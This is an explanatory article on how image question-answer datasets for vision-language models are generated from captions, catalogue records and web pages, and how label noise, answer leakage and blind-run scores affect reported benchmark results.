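# Synthetic and web-scraped image question-answer pairs: how they are made, how they go wrong, and how far they inflate vision-language model scores

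## What image question-answer pairs are and what they are used for

A vision-language model is a computer program that takes images and text as input and produces text. Given a photo of a bird and the question "What kind of bird is this?", it might write "a seagull". Developers train such models on image question-answer pairs and test them on other pairs. Each pair, also called a *triple*, consists of an image, a question about it, and the answer that counts as correct.

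People wrote the first image-question-answer triples by looking at images and asking questions about them. Language models now write many triples from captions, medical reports or catalogue records, often without access to the image, and other programs extract existing questions from web pages. These methods are cheap and fast, but they produce some triples with wrong answers, some with answers that anyone could guess, and some test questions that are effectively already in a model's training data. It is hard to establish how much these flaws harm the models and distort the scores that developers publish.

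### Inside a vision-language model

Most of these models have three parts, which *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) explains at textbook length. An image encoder cuts the picture into small patches, for example 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each into a list of numbers. A connecting layer, often called a projector, converts those lists into the format the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the converted patches and the question as a single sequence and writes an answer.

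The language model can be by far the largest part. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (Lee, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the encoder has about 400 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), the projector 50 million and the language model 743 billion. The language model had learned from text alone before the team attached an encoder to it, so it already knew a lot about the world, such as what gulls eat, how tall doors are and which diseases affect which organs. A model needs this knowledge to say anything useful about a picture, but the knowledge also lets it answer some questions about a picture without receiving the picture.

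### Training and testing with triples

In instruction tuning, developers train a model on requests paired with good responses, so that it learns to do what a user asks. For each triple, the training procedure looks at the probability that the model gives to the recorded answer and adjusts the parameters to raise it. With N triples of image x, question q and answer a, the quantity to minimise is

L = −(1/N) Σ log p(aᵢ | xᵢ, qᵢ)

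An answer that the model gives probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum, and one with probability 0.01 adds 4.6. Training therefore adjusts the model most strongly toward answers that it gives a low probability. The formula uses only the *answer key*, the answer that the dataset counts as correct, whether or not it is true of the image.

*FineVision* (Wiedmann, Zohar and colleagues, 2025) merges more than 200 public sources into one training collection with 17 million images and 89 million turns, where a turn is one request and its response. Many of the sources did not start out as questions, so the team put prompts such as "Describe this image" in front of existing captions and turned records like "cat left of dog" into yes/no questions.

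Reinforcement learning with a checkable answer uses the same triples differently. The model writes its own response, reasoning included, and a program compares the final answer with the answer key. In the definition that *HopChain* (2026) gives, the reward is 1 if the two are equivalent and 0 otherwise. Lee and colleagues had their model write eight responses to each problem and measured each reward against the average of the eight; training then made the better responses more likely and the worse ones less so. (Their reward also had parts for format and for showing some reasoning.)

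This only works if a program can check the answers. In *Vero*, Sarch, Cai and colleagues (2026) used ten rules for this, including exact text match, letter match for multiple choice, numerical comparison, and grading of open-ended responses from 1 to 10 by a second language model. They also removed datasets of yes/no questions, because random guessing earns the full reward half the time.

For testing, developers use triples that they try to keep out of the training data. They give the model each image and question, compare its answers with the answer keys, and report the share it got right. When images, questions or captions from the test also appear in the training data, this is called train-test overlap.

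### Scoring, chance and the blind run

A multiple-choice question has a fixed list of options. One is the answer key and the others are *distractors*. Scoring only requires comparing the model's chosen letter with the key, but a model can also get questions right by guessing. The *chance level* is the accuracy expected from random guessing, which is 25% with four options. A model that can answer 40% of four-option questions and guesses at random on the rest scores 55% on average, because it guesses correctly on a quarter of the remaining 60%.

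Chance scores differ a good deal between tests. Lee and colleagues put chance at 12.2% for MMMU-Pro, a set of college-exam questions with images, and at 41.9% for the single-image part of BLINK, a set of visual perception tasks. A score of 45% would be about 33 points above chance on MMMU-Pro but only about 3 points above it on that part of BLINK.

The official chance level also assumes that every wrong option is plausible. If two of four options are absurd, someone who hasn't seen the image can rule them out and guess correctly half the time, but the published chance level stays at 25%. Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) tried to avoid this problem in *VQA*, the dataset that gave visual question answering its name, where each multiple-choice question has 18 options. Some of the wrong options came from people who answered the question without seeing the image, so that common sense alone would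 not pick out the right one. Others were the most popular answers in the whole dataset, such as "yes", "2" and "white", and the rest were random answers.

Open-ended questions have no options, so the model must produce the answer itself. The difficulty moves to the comparison. One person calls a wall white, another calls it tan, a third off-white, and all of them may be right. Agrawal and colleagues collected ten human answers per question and gave a model's answer the score

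accuracy = min(number of people who gave that answer / 3, 1)

If six people wrote "white" and two wrote "tan", then "white" earns full marks and "tan" earns two thirds. The comparison ignores capitals, punctuation and articles, but the words must otherwise match exactly. Grading in specialist fields takes more judgement. Lau, Gayen and colleagues graded answers by hand in *A dataset of clinically generated visual questions and answers about radiology images* (2018), and gave half a point for "right lung" where the answer key was "right upper lobe". Open-ended questions have no fixed chance level, though a model that answers "yes" to every yes/no question still scores points.

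None of this shows whether the model used the image. The standard check is a *blind run*, in which the model gets the question but not the image. Lee and colleagues pair every test with a blind run, using the same model and text, and report the difference between the two scores. If a model scores nearly as well blind, most of its score does not depend on the image.

Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, show how this can happen with a question that seems thoroughly visual: "How tall is the refrigerator in this image?" Standard refrigerators are about 150 to 180 cm tall, so a model that has learned this from text can give a good answer without the picture. In their view, the question then fails to measure visual estimation, which was its purpose, even though the model's knowledge is genuine. They also point out that the blind run can show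 that the image was unnecessary, but not why.

### Why builders turned to automatic methods

Writing image-question-answer triples by hand is slow. Agrawal and colleagues needed a crowd of paid online workers to produce about 760,000 questions and ten million answers. They told the workers to write questions that would stump an imaginary "smart robot" but that any human could answer from the picture. Changpinyo and Kukliansky (2022), in *Rewriting Image Captions for Visual Question Answering Data Creation*, call creating such data "time consuming and onerous" and suggest that researchers had preferred to work on better models.

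Careful annotation takes even more work. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, had 15 trained annotators build a test of about 18,000 questions on AI-generated and real images. For the standard questions, one annotator wrote each item and at least three others checked it. The team derived about 31% of the test's questions mechanically from labels that recorded whether an image was real or generated.

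In some fields, ordinary workers cannot write the questions. Lau and colleagues recruited 15 clinical trainees, who produced 3,515 questions on 315 radiology images in 60 hours of specialist time, or about 59 questions an hour. Even at that fast rate, the 89 million turns in FineVision would take about 1.5 million hours, or 750 years of full-time work. Most of those turns need no clinician, but there are too many for cheaper labour to make up the difference.

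*Feasibility Study of CLIP-Based Key Slice Selection in CT Images* says that expert-written medical sets are good but small, and that training a model for a specialised field takes far more data. As an alternative, it cites PMC-VQA, a set of 227,000 triples that ChatGPT generated from the captions of figures in medical articles. Languages other than English have a similar shortage. Sugiura, Sasagawa and colleagues (2026), describing *Jagle*, a Japanese collection of 9.2 million examples, say that human annotation would be ideal but is impractical at the volume training requires.

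### Where a triple comes from

Triples can be sorted by what the writer worked from. In the oldest kind, a person looks at the image and writes the question. The VQA dataset and the radiology set of Lau and colleagues were both made this way, although the trainees who wrote the radiology questions also had captions with some of the findings, to help them avoid misreading the scan.

In the second kind, a program derives the question and answer from a *source text*, the caption, report, catalogue record or web page that supplied the information. *Parameter Efficient Multimodal Instruction Tuning for Romanian Vision Language Models* (2025) gives a clear example. A language model received five captions of each photo, but not the photo itself, then wrote questions about them and answered using only what the captions contained. Of the resulting 31,783 triples, 80% were used for training and 20%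 for testing.

A program extracts the third kind from web pages, typically homework sites or forums. Jia, Li and colleagues (2025) gathered exam-style problems this way in *VisualWebInstruct*. A person probably wrote the original question with the figure in view, but the program has to match the right figure to the right question. More than half of the questions they extracted came without an answer, so a language model had to supply one.

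Real datasets mix these origins. In much of Jagle, a model writes the questions from the image and, where one exists, the caption, because a caption can name a person the model would not recognise. Part of an answer may therefore come from the caption, even though the model has the image.

### One caption, three questions

In a hypothetical photo, a dog is in mid-leap with its jaws around a disc and blurred grass behind it. The owner captioned the photo "a brown dog catches a frisbee in a park". A language model receives only the caption and writes three questions.

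The first is "What colour is the dog?", with the answer key "brown" and the distractors "black", "white" and "grey". This question is sound because its wording does not contain the answer and anyone with the photo can check it. A model that isn't shown the photo may still do better than 25% on questions like this because many dogs are brown, but that isn't a fault in the question.

The second is "What is the dog doing as it catches the frisbee?", with the answer key "catching a frisbee". The answer key matches the photo, but nobody needs the photo because the question already contains the answer. This is an obvious case of answer leakage. Any model that can read the question can score a point on it in a test, and training on it teaches a model almost nothing about images.

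The third is "Where is the dog?", with the answer key "in a park" and the distractors "in a back garden", "on a school field" and "on a beach". The grass rules out the beach, but not the garden or the school field. The answer key is probably true, because the owner was there and knows that it was a park, but no one can confirm it from the photo, so it is label noise. A model that answers "in a back garden" loses the point even though it has read the image just as well as one that answers "in a park". In training, the same triple rewards a model for naming a park whenever an image shows a dog on grass.

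A text-only filter could catch the second question, because the fault is in the wording. It would miss the third, because the caption contains the word "park" and the filter has no access to the photo, which shows only grass.

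## Writing questions from captions

Grammar rules can turn a caption into a question. For example, replacing "a horse" with "what" in "A man is riding a horse" and moving "what" to the front gives "What is the man riding?", with "horse" as the answer. Ren, Kiros and Zemel (2015) give this example in *Exploring Models and Data for Image Question Answering*, and they used similar rules to build COCO-QA, a dataset about nine times the size of the only public one at the time. Language models have since replaced the grammar rules, but many dataset builders still start from a caption, so errors and gaps in the caption carry over to the questions.

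### Rules and templates

Ren and colleagues took their captions from COCO, a collection of more than 120,000 everyday photos, each with five human-written captions. A parser analysed the grammar of each caption. The program then split compound sentences, changed "a" to "the" and looked for a word that could serve as an answer. The questions covered objects, numbers, colours and locations. Colour questions were the easiest, because the program only had to find an adjective and its noun and fill in a template. For location questions, it searched phrases that began with "in" and used extra rules to exclude clothing, since the hat in "a man in a hat" is not a location.

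Object questions made up 70% of the 117,684 triples, colour questions 17%, number questions 7% and location questions 6%. Every answer was a single word, which kept scoring simple. The team removed answers that appeared too often or too rarely, so always guessing the most common answer for each question type scored only 7%. Even so, a model that received only the text of the question scored 37.5%, against 57.8% for the best model with images. Images added little on number questions, where the scores were 45.3% without them and 47.7% with them.

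The rules often failed on long captions because the algorithm cut them into pieces and could not handle their clauses. According to *Visual Question Answering* (2016), a review of the field, a significant number of COCO-QA's questions are ungrammatical or make no sense. One of them begins "What does an intersection show on one side and two double-decker buses".

In *WeaQA* (2020), Banerjee, Gokhale and colleagues extended the rules and argued that captions were in some ways a better starting point than human questions. COCO's organisers had told caption writers not to describe past or future events, or what a person in the photo might say, whereas the people who answered questions for the VQA dataset were free to speculate. One VQA question asks how many doors a car has. The photo shows two, but most cars have four, so it isn't clear which number a model should give.

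WeaQA also generated yes/no questions, which need care because a caption rarely says what is missing from a photo. From "A man is wearing a hat and sitting" the program made "Is there a man wearing a hat and sitting", with the answer "yes". For a "no" it either negated the sentence or swapped in a similar object that was absent from the image, here a dog. To add variety, language models paraphrased the questions or translated them into another language and back. A third method produced 2.5 million short questions about who did what, such as "what is someone holding?", with the answer "an apple". The result had 90,000 different answers, far more than the VQA dataset, but it lacked about 200 of that dataset's answers, including clock times and names like "LA Clippers", which the captions did not contain.

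### The VQ2A pipeline

*All You May Need for VQA are Image Captions* (Changpinyo, Kukliansky and colleagues, 2022) replaced the templates with language models and added a check on the output. Its method, VQ2A, starts from a caption, such as "Two bears are laying down on the ice", and works only with text until the last step, when it attaches the image.

First, a parser picks out candidate answers from the caption, such as "two", "bears", "laying down" and "on the ice". The program adds "yes" and "no" to every list, because captions don't contain them. Second, a language model receives the caption with one candidate and writes a question that the candidate answers. Third, another language model receives the caption and the question, but not the candidate, and writes its own answer. Finally, the program compares the two answers and keeps the pair if they are similar enough. This is called a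 round-trip check, since it goes from answer to question and back to an answer.

The measure of similarity is the F1 score,

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

where P is the share of the candidate's words that appear in the second answer, and R is the share of the second answer's words that appear in the candidate. Articles don't count. If the candidate is "laying" and the second answer is "laying down on the ice", then P is 1 and R is 1/4, so F1 is 0.4. The team set the threshold at 0.54 by hand.

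| Candidate answer | Question | Answer from the caption | F1 | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| two | How many bears are laying on the ice? | two | 1.0 | yes |
| laying | What are the bears doing? | laying down on the ice | 0.4 | no |
| laying down | What are the bears doing? | laying down on the ice | 0.67 | yes |
| no | Are the bears sleeping? | yes | 0.0 | no |
| zero | How many people are sitting down? | (no check) | – | yes |

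People seldom write captions that give a count of zero, so for pairs like the one in the last row, the program takes a "how many" question from another caption and sets the answer to "zero". It doesn't run the check on these pairs, so an answer could be wrong if, for example, someone is sitting down in the photo of the bears. When the team inspected 200 such questions, only about 4.5% of the zeros were wrong.

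Changpinyo and colleagues ran the pipeline on two sources. COCO captions gave 3.5 million training triples. Conceptual Captions, which pairs 3.3 million web images with their alt text (the description a website attaches to an image), gave 13.3 million. Four of them then judged whether the image justified the answer in 800 triples from each set. On the 50 items per set that all four rated, agreement was fairly good, and better for COCO. They accepted 87.3% of the COCO triples and 66.0% of the alt-text triples. Changpinyo and Kukliansky attribute the difference to how closely the captions relate to their images. If the samples are representative, about 4.5 million of the alt-text triples were faulty.

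### Why the round-trip check misses so much

Apart from the borrowed zeros, all of those faulty triples had passed the check. It could miss their faults because neither language model receives the image. The check establishes that someone reading the caption would give the candidate answer, but a dataset of image questions needs answers that someone looking at the image would give. The first implies the second only if the caption is true, the image shows what the caption states, and the models have understood the caption.

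For the question "Where is the dog?" from the frisbee caption, the second model finds "in a park" in the caption, F1 is 1.0, and the program keeps a triple that no one could confirm from the photo. The question that already mentions catching the frisbee would also pass. A real question from the web set asks whether a tumbler is dishwasher safe, and its answer is "no". The seller presumably knows this, but a photo of a blue cup doesn't show it.

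In the sleeping bears example, the caption describes the bears only as lying down, so it supports neither "yes" nor "no". The program dropped the pair because the two models guessed differently. If both had guessed "no", it would have kept a triple that neither the caption nor the image supported.

Changpinyo and colleagues say they expect nearly everything in a caption to be present in the image. This is reasonable for COCO, where annotators followed careful guidelines, but much less so for alt text. It is also doubtful for longer source texts, such as catalogue records or the radiology reports behind ReXVQA, a set of chest X-ray questions. The check does catch many badly written questions. It removed 42% of questions beginning "Are the" from the COCO set and 68% from the web set, though only 8% and 10% of those beginning "What color". It tests whether the question and answer fit the caption,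 so the builder needs another test for whether they fit the image.

### Did the VQ2A triples work as training data?

Changpinyo and colleagues trained a model only on their triples and tested it zero-shot, meaning that it had trained on no examples from the test datasets. With the COCO triples, it scored 60.0% on VQA2.0, the second version of the human-written VQA dataset, compared with 46.8% for WeaQA. On GQA, a set of program-generated questions that emphasise reasoning, it scored 51.3%, compared with 33.7% for WeaQA. Training on the web triples first and then the COCO triples added about a point on each dataset. The same model scored 68.8% and 61.8% when trained on the target datasets' own questions, so the synthetic triples closed much of the gap between WeaQA and training on those questions. With the web triples alone, the model still scored 56.5% on VQA2.0, even though those triples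 have a much higher error rate.

Much of this came from covering the right types of answer. A model trained on COCO-QA scored 11.7% on VQA2.0, where fewer than a third of the answers are nouns, while one trained only on VQ2A's yes/no triples scored 38.4%.

The team also trained versions that received only the questions, without the images. With the COCO triples, these versions scored 48.9% on VQA2.0 and 44.4% on GQA, so the images added about 11 points and 7 points. The large zero-shot gain is real, but much of what the model learned was which answers tend to go with which questions.

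### Large language models take over

By 2023 a single language model could do the whole job from one set of instructions. In *Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) used this to make training data for LLaVA, an early vision-language assistant. They gave a text-only GPT-4 the five COCO captions of each photo and a list of object boxes, each with the object's name and four coordinates. If a backpack's box starts 38% of the way across the image and a person's box starts at 68%, the person is probably to the right of the backpack. Several boxes labelled "person" give a rough count of people. GPT-4 could therefore write about position and number even when the captions mentioned neither.

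The instructions told GPT-4 to answer as if it were seeing the image, and to ask only questions with definite answers. GPT-4 produced 58,000 conversations, 23,000 detailed descriptions and 77,000 reasoning items, guided by a few examples of each kind that the team wrote by hand. In one reasoning item, about a group of people with luggage around a car, the question is "What challenges do these people face?" The answer is fitting the luggage into the car, which was already in one of the captions.

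GPT-4 could not check what it wrote against the photo. A bounding box records that there is a suitcase but not what colour it is, and if the captions don't mention the colour either, any answer about it is a guess. *To See is to Believe* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2023) shows several LLaVA pairs with wrong answers about details such as colour and location.

One of two responses was to hold the language model more strictly to its source. Cha, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Visually Dehallucinative Instruction Generation*, gave text-only GPT models COCO captions with firm instructions to add nothing, and got about 870,000 question-answer pairs. They then trained the same vision-language model on either their data or LLaVA's and asked it what objects were in a photo. With LLaVA's data, 76% of its answers mentioned an object that wasn't there, compared with 9% with the new data. Length may explain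 some of this gap, since LLaVA's answers average 61 words and the new ones 5, and a long answer has more chances to include something false. However, the model trained on the new data also named more of the objects that were in the photo, so it wasn't just saying less.

The other response was to supply the image. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, 110,000 photos with their object boxes and collected 220,000 conversations and descriptions. Replacing LLaVA's data with these raised scores on two tests of open-ended answers, from 70.7 to 76.7 and from 35.4 to 40.2 for the larger of two models. Results on other tests were mixed. On POPE, which tests whether models report objects that aren't in the image, the smaller model fell from 85.9 to 84.0 and the larger one from 85.9 to 85.3. Access to the photos added detail to the training data but didn't clearly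 reduce the resulting models' tendency to invent objects.

### Figures in medical articles

Scientific articles contain a huge number of images with expert captions, and they are one of the few large public sources of such images for medicine. To build *PMC-VQA*, the set of 227,000 medical triples, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023) started with 381,000 figures from these articles. They asked ChatGPT to write five multiple-choice questions per caption, each with four options and answerable from the caption. After discarding badly formatted output, they had 1,497,808 pairs. Most of these were unusable, for two different reasons.

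Some questions, such as which type of MRI scan shows a bright signal in marrow oedema, could be answered without the figure. To find them, the team split the data in half, trained a text-only language model on each half and had it answer the questions in the other. The model answered each question five times, with the options in a new order each time, and the team dropped the question if at least three answers were right. Random guessing would get about 10% of questions dropped. The filter removed 43%, so guessing can't explain most of the removals.

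Other questions, such as "How many patients were classified into the middle stage?", could not be answered from the image without the caption. The team labelled 2,192 questions by hand as answerable from the image or not, and trained a classifier on most of them. The classifier was right on 82% of the rest. When the team applied it to the whole set, it removed nearly three quarters of the remaining questions and left 226,946, or 15% of what ChatGPT had written.

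Zhang and colleagues checked 2,000 items by hand to make a cleaner test, and estimated that over 80% of the cases they looked at were fit to keep. A substantial minority of the unchecked items could therefore be bad. On the clean test, GPT-4 scored 25.7% from the questions alone, which is about chance, so the text-only filter seems to have worked. It scored 89.3% when it could read the original captions, so the answers mostly fit the captions, though for the reasons above they may not fit the images.

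*HuatuoGPT-Vision, Towards Injecting Medical Visual Knowledge into Multimodal LLMs at Scale* (Chen, Gui and colleagues, 2024) compares using the caption, the image, or both on a single figure, which shows three slices of a brain scan after an operation. According to the caption, the scan used no contrast dye, and a haemorrhage and some swelling have gone. A text-only GPT-4 rewrote the caption fluently but treated the three slices as one. GPT-4V, given only the image, described three slices but wrongly reported contrast dye in two of them. With both image and caption, it got the slices and the dye right.

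Chen and colleagues treat this last version as the good one, and it is the best of the three. But it also includes the claim that an earlier build-up of fluid has receded, which no single scan can show. The model was given the image and still copied part of the patient's history from the caption. Supplying both the image and the caption makes each kind of error less common, but both still occur.

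The team used this method to write 1.3 million training items. A general model trained on them averaged 62.7% on four medical tests. The same model averaged 55.6% when trained on LLaVA-Med, which a text-only model wrote, and 51.0% when trained on neither set. It is hard to say how much of the difference comes from the images, because the new set also had over ten times as many question-answer items as LLaVA-Med.

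### Current filters

Recent pipelines tend to supply the image from the start and put most of the effort into filtering. *CaptionQA* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is an example, since its questions come from images despite its name. It tests captions by having a vision-language model describe an image and a text-only model try to answer questions from the description. Human experts and GPT-5 listed 69 kinds of information that a useful caption might need, such as an object's colour or whether a table has headers. For each image and each kind, three OpenAI models wrote multiple-choice questions, or nothing if no valid question was possible.

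The questions then went through four filters:

- A text-only model answered each question ten times without the image, with the options in random order. The team discarded any question that it got right clearly more often than chance.
- A program grouped questions about the same image that meant nearly the same thing, and kept the most typical one from each group.
- GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the remaining questions with the image. Besides the normal options, they could mark a question as ambiguous, as impossible to answer from the image, as unsuitable for testing captions, or as having no correct option. A question went straight into the test only if both models chose the recorded answer.
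- People looked at everything else, and repaired or deleted it.

This left 33,027 questions on 657 images. In samples of 50 questions from each of four domains, 86% to 88% were correct before the last two steps and 95% to 100% after them. The improvement is clear, but the samples are too small to give a precise final error rate. Yang and colleagues report that the automatic agreement step also cut human review by more than 90%.

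Unlike the round trip in VQ2A, this check uses the image, but models can still agree on a wrong answer. GPT-5 was also one of the three models that wrote the questions, so for some items the only independent opinion came from Gemini. GPT-5 answers about 98% of the questions correctly from the images, but this result is less impressive given that most questions are in the test only because GPT-5 agreed with the answer.

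*MHPR* (2026), a benchmark about people in images, falls between the old approach and the new one. A language model writes the questions from annotations that other programs have made, so they are still based on text, as in VQ2A. Three vision-language models then answer each question from the image, and if their answers are consistent, the item can go directly into the training or test data. People check the hard and ambiguous cases.

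### What people leave out of captions

Better filters can remove bad questions, but they can't add questions about details that the captions leave out. People write captions to tell others something worth knowing. Someone who photographs a cat and a dog will write "a cat and a dog", without adding that the cat is to the left of the dog or that there are no parrots. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026) explains this by the ordinary rules of conversation, under which people say as much as the listener needs and leave out the obvious. Writers tend to omit exact counts because counting is extra work and few readers care whether there were six cats or just a group of them.

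To measure the effect, Kamath and colleagues searched several collections for words that express position, number, negation or time, then read samples of 100 to see how often the text really described something visible. Their estimates, as a percentage of all entries, include these:

| Collection | Position | Count | Negation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION (web alt text) | 0.1 | 1.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
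| COCO captions | 3.7 | 10.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5 training text | 4.7 | 6.0 | 1.4 | 0.6 |

For comparison, the word "black" alone appears in 3.2% of LAION's captions. The LLaVA-1.5 row includes older question datasets as well as GPT-4's output.

The same gaps show up in the questions. "How many" opens 11% of the human-written questions in VQA2.0. In VQ2A, it opens 2.2% of the questions from COCO captions and 0.5% of those from alt text. The alt-text figure is low partly because the published version of Conceptual Captions has no digits. Questions about absence are so scarce that both WeaQA and VQ2A had to add them artificially. Ren and colleagues noticed the tendency in 2015 and saw an advantage in it, because objects that people mention in descriptions are easier for a model to detect.

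Questions that begin "Where is" or "Where are" make up about 10% of VQ2A's COCO set, compared with 2.5% of VQA2.0. But captions mostly support answers that name a place or a surface, such as "in the car" or "on the ice", and seldom indicate which of two objects is on the left.

What people write in captions depends on the instructions they are given. Kamath and colleagues found that people captioning the same photos mentioned count and position two to three times as often with the instructions from two later datasets as with COCO's. When instructions were written to elicit it, people also described what was absent and what happened before or after.

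Longer captions help too, up to a point. In CaptionQA, a text-only model scored 54.5% with Gemini 2.5 Pro's very short captions and 90.1% with its long ones. But even detailed captions leave out useful information. When GPT-5's own descriptions replaced the images, its accuracy fell by about 5 points on shopping pages and 14 points on scenes for robots, where the missing details often concerned the activity and the task.

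## Questions from catalogue records and web pages

Captions leave out whatever their writers found too obvious or too dull to mention. Museum catalogues have fewer such gaps because curators fill in the same fields, such as material, maker, date and place of origin, for each object. Encyclopedias and homework websites add millions of facts and questions that captions wouldn't contain. But the people who wrote these sources had much more information than a single photo provides, so many of the resulting answers are true even though the image doesn't show them.

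### From a museum record to a triple

*Understanding Museum Exhibits using Vision-Language Reasoning* (Balauca, Garai and colleagues, 2024) describes MUSEUM-65, a set of 65 million images of museum objects with 200 million question-answer pairs. About 95% of the set comes from three large online collections, the Digital Public Library of America, Europeana and the Smithsonian. The rest comes from 12 other museums.

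A catalogue record lists an object's attributes and their values, such as "artist: Leonardo Da Vinci" or "material: wood, iron". To make a triple, a program takes the object's photo, adds a fixed question for the attribute, such as "Who is the artist of the object?", and uses the value as the answer. If a value has several parts, like wood and iron, each part counts as a valid answer.

Preparing the records was most of the work and took ten experts three months. Some museums published each record as one long string, so the experts had to work out what separated the attributes. They removed inventory numbers, dimensions and other details they considered redundant, set aside very long values, and skipped attributes with no known value. They also wrote 63 questions by hand, varying the wording between museums. For example, one version asks for an object's primary material and another asks what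 material was used, but the answer to both comes from the same attribute.

The program copies each value straight from the record, so no language model can invent anything. The drawback is that 63 questions cover 200 million pairs, so each question occurs about three million times on average, always with the same kind of answer. A model trained on such a dataset can learn the patterns in its questions and answers without learning much about the objects.

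### What the museum scores measure

Balauca and colleagues compared several models on questions about an object's title and its place of origin. GPT-4o scored 22.03 on titles and 33.33 on places. LLaVA, a much smaller model, started at 10.13 and 23.42. After fine-tuning (further training) on 20 million objects from MUSEUM-65, it scored 57 on titles and 70 on places, beating GPT-4o by 35 and 37 points.

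LLaVA may have become better at interpreting images, or it may have learned facts about these collections or how cataloguers word things. A model can lose points for wording alone. If a record gives "united kingdom" and GPT-4o answers "England", a program that compares words finds no match, although both answers may be right.

Some of the gain comes from the form of the answers. Balauca and colleagues report how often at least one word of a model's answer appears in a valid answer, which they call partial precision, and how often every word does, which they call complete precision. They also wrote 515 questions about test images that asked for information beyond the records, such as the artist's nationality or the main religion of the country of origin. On these, fine-tuning raised LLaVA's partial precision only from 27.2% to 29.7%, but its complete precision from 1.55% to 25.8%. The original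 model's answers contained a right word almost as often, so fine-tuning mostly taught it to answer in only a word or two.

Brevity can't explain the rise in partial precision from 23% to 81% on ordinary catalogue questions. LLaVA had learned something about the catalogues, and most of the gain came early. It reached 73% after one pass through a million objects, about a fiftieth of the English-language part of the set. So it had probably learned something fairly general, perhaps what British photographs tend to look like or only which answers are common.

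The model could get many questions right by giving common answers. "United kingdom" is the recorded place of origin about nine million times, nearly six times as often as the runner-up, Texas. A blind run would show how much of the score of 70 comes from such regularities, but Balauca and colleagues don't report one. When they replaced the usual photos of about 5,000 objects with ones from another angle, LLaVA's partial precision fell only from 58.1% to 56.1%. They see this as a sign that the model copes well with new viewpoints. That may be right, but the score would also hold steady if the model made little use of the photos.

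Ten museum experts answered 850 of the questions. The fine-tuned models did clearly better than the experts on places, types and subjects, but only about as well on materials, which people can often judge just by looking. An expert can know a lot about museums without knowing which of several reasonable words a cataloguer chose. When five experts answered the same 63 questions, only 52.7% of the other answers matched the most popular one. The models' lead is useful for cataloguing, but it is weak evidence that they get more information from the images than the experts or GPT-4o do.

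It is also unclear how different the test objects are from the training objects. The English part of the set has 42 million objects for training, 2 million for validation and 6 million for testing. Counting objects rather than photos suggests that all views of an object went to the same side, but the paper gives no rule for the split. Even a split by object would leave parts of the same collection on both sides. The most common creator in the records, Robert John Welch, appears 4,128 times. If the split was random, many of his works are in the training data and others are in the test, and a model can score well by recognising what belongs to a familiar archive. This would help a museum label the rest of that archive, but not unfamiliar objects from elsewhere.

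### Facts that no photo shows

Some of the 63 questions have no visible answer, such as "Who is the holder of the object?" and "From which collection has this object been taken?" Two coins struck from the same die can have different donors and be in different museums, and nobody can tell from the photos which is which. The answer keys may be accurate as records, but they are label noise when used as answers to questions about an image, like the "park" in the frisbee caption.

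A model could in principle recognise the object and recall its catalogue record, as many people could with the *Mona Lisa*. This rarely works for ordinary museum objects. *Pothen* (Jiang, Kabir and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4.1-mini on photos of 750 objects from the Metropolitan Museum of Art and the Getty. The model offered an identification for 16 of them, and only 3 matched the museums' catalogues.

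An object's style is evidence of when and where it was made, but not proof, because an American factory can make a vase that looks Dutch. Jiang and colleagues asked nine models for each object's title, culture, period, origin and creator, and a language model compared the answers with the curators' records. On average, the models got 36% to 50% of the fields right, but they got all five right for only 2% to 8% of objects. Many of their errors followed the object's style. One model called an American butter dish from 1885 European, another called it Japanese and a third called it Chinese.

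To measure what the photos contributed, Jiang and colleagues gave two of the models only the museum's name and the object's title. This is close to a blind run, although some titles are strong hints. A "kylix", for example, is a Greek drinking cup. The table gives the percentage of answers that matched the record.

| Field | GPT-4.1-mini, photo | GPT-4.1-mini, museum and title | GPT-5.4-mini, photo | GPT-5.4-mini, museum and title |
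|---|---|---|---|---|
| Culture | 60.3 | 31.5 | 59.1 | 36.9 |
| Period | 58.9 | 26.7 | 50.3 | 32.9 |
| Origin | 50.8 | 36.1 | 51.1 | 38.5 |
| Creator | 36.4 | 43.7 | 39.1 | 44.1 |

The photos clearly help with culture, period and origin, so where an object comes from is a fair but hard question to ask about an image. Photos lower the scores on creator questions because of how those questions are scored. For 327 of the 750 objects, the record lists the maker as unknown or leaves the field blank, and a model scores a point by declining to name anyone. Without photos, both models declined about 97% of the time. On the 423 objects with a named maker, GPT-4.1-mini scored 15.6% with the photo and 1.2% without it.

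### Encyclopedic questions about labelled photos

Some dataset builders deliberately ask about facts the picture doesn't show, to test whether a model can both recognise a subject and supply a fact about it. They start from labelled photos, look up each subject in an encyclopedia or database, and ask about a fact they find there.

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can Pre-trained Vision and Language Models Answer Visual Information-Seeking Questions?*, built InfoSeek this way. They took photos of landmarks, animals, food, aircraft and other things from nine existing collections and linked them to Wikidata, a public database of facts. If the database lists Antonio Barluzzi as the architect of the Dominus Flevit Church, a template produces "Who designed this building?", and a photo of the church completes the triple. Annotators wrote templates for 300 kinds of fact, which gave 1.35 million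 triples about 11,481 subjects. In a hand check of 500 examples, at most 1.2% were wrong, whereas about a third of VQ2A's triples from web captions were faulty. (InfoSeek also has 8,900 questions that people wrote out of curiosity, before anyone had looked up the answers.)

In *Encyclopedic VQA*, Mensink, Uijlings and colleagues (2023) combined Wikipedia with labelled photos of species and landmarks. For most of the questions, they ran VQ2A's question generator on Wikipedia articles instead of captions, typically getting hundreds of question-answer pairs per article. They kept only questions that named the article's subject, which cut the number by a factor of 20, and annotators approved about 80% of the questions they received. A language model then replaced the name with a general term, changing "Where is the Église Saint-Cannat located?" to "Where is this church located?" The finished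 dataset, Encyclopedic-VQA, has 221,000 question-answer pairs with up to five photos each, or about a million image-question-answer triples.

The annotators never saw the photos and confirmed only that the article supported the answer, so every triple also depends on the photo being correctly labelled and showing enough of the church for someone to recognise it. Mensink and colleagues expected the general wording to make the photo necessary, since every church has its own location.

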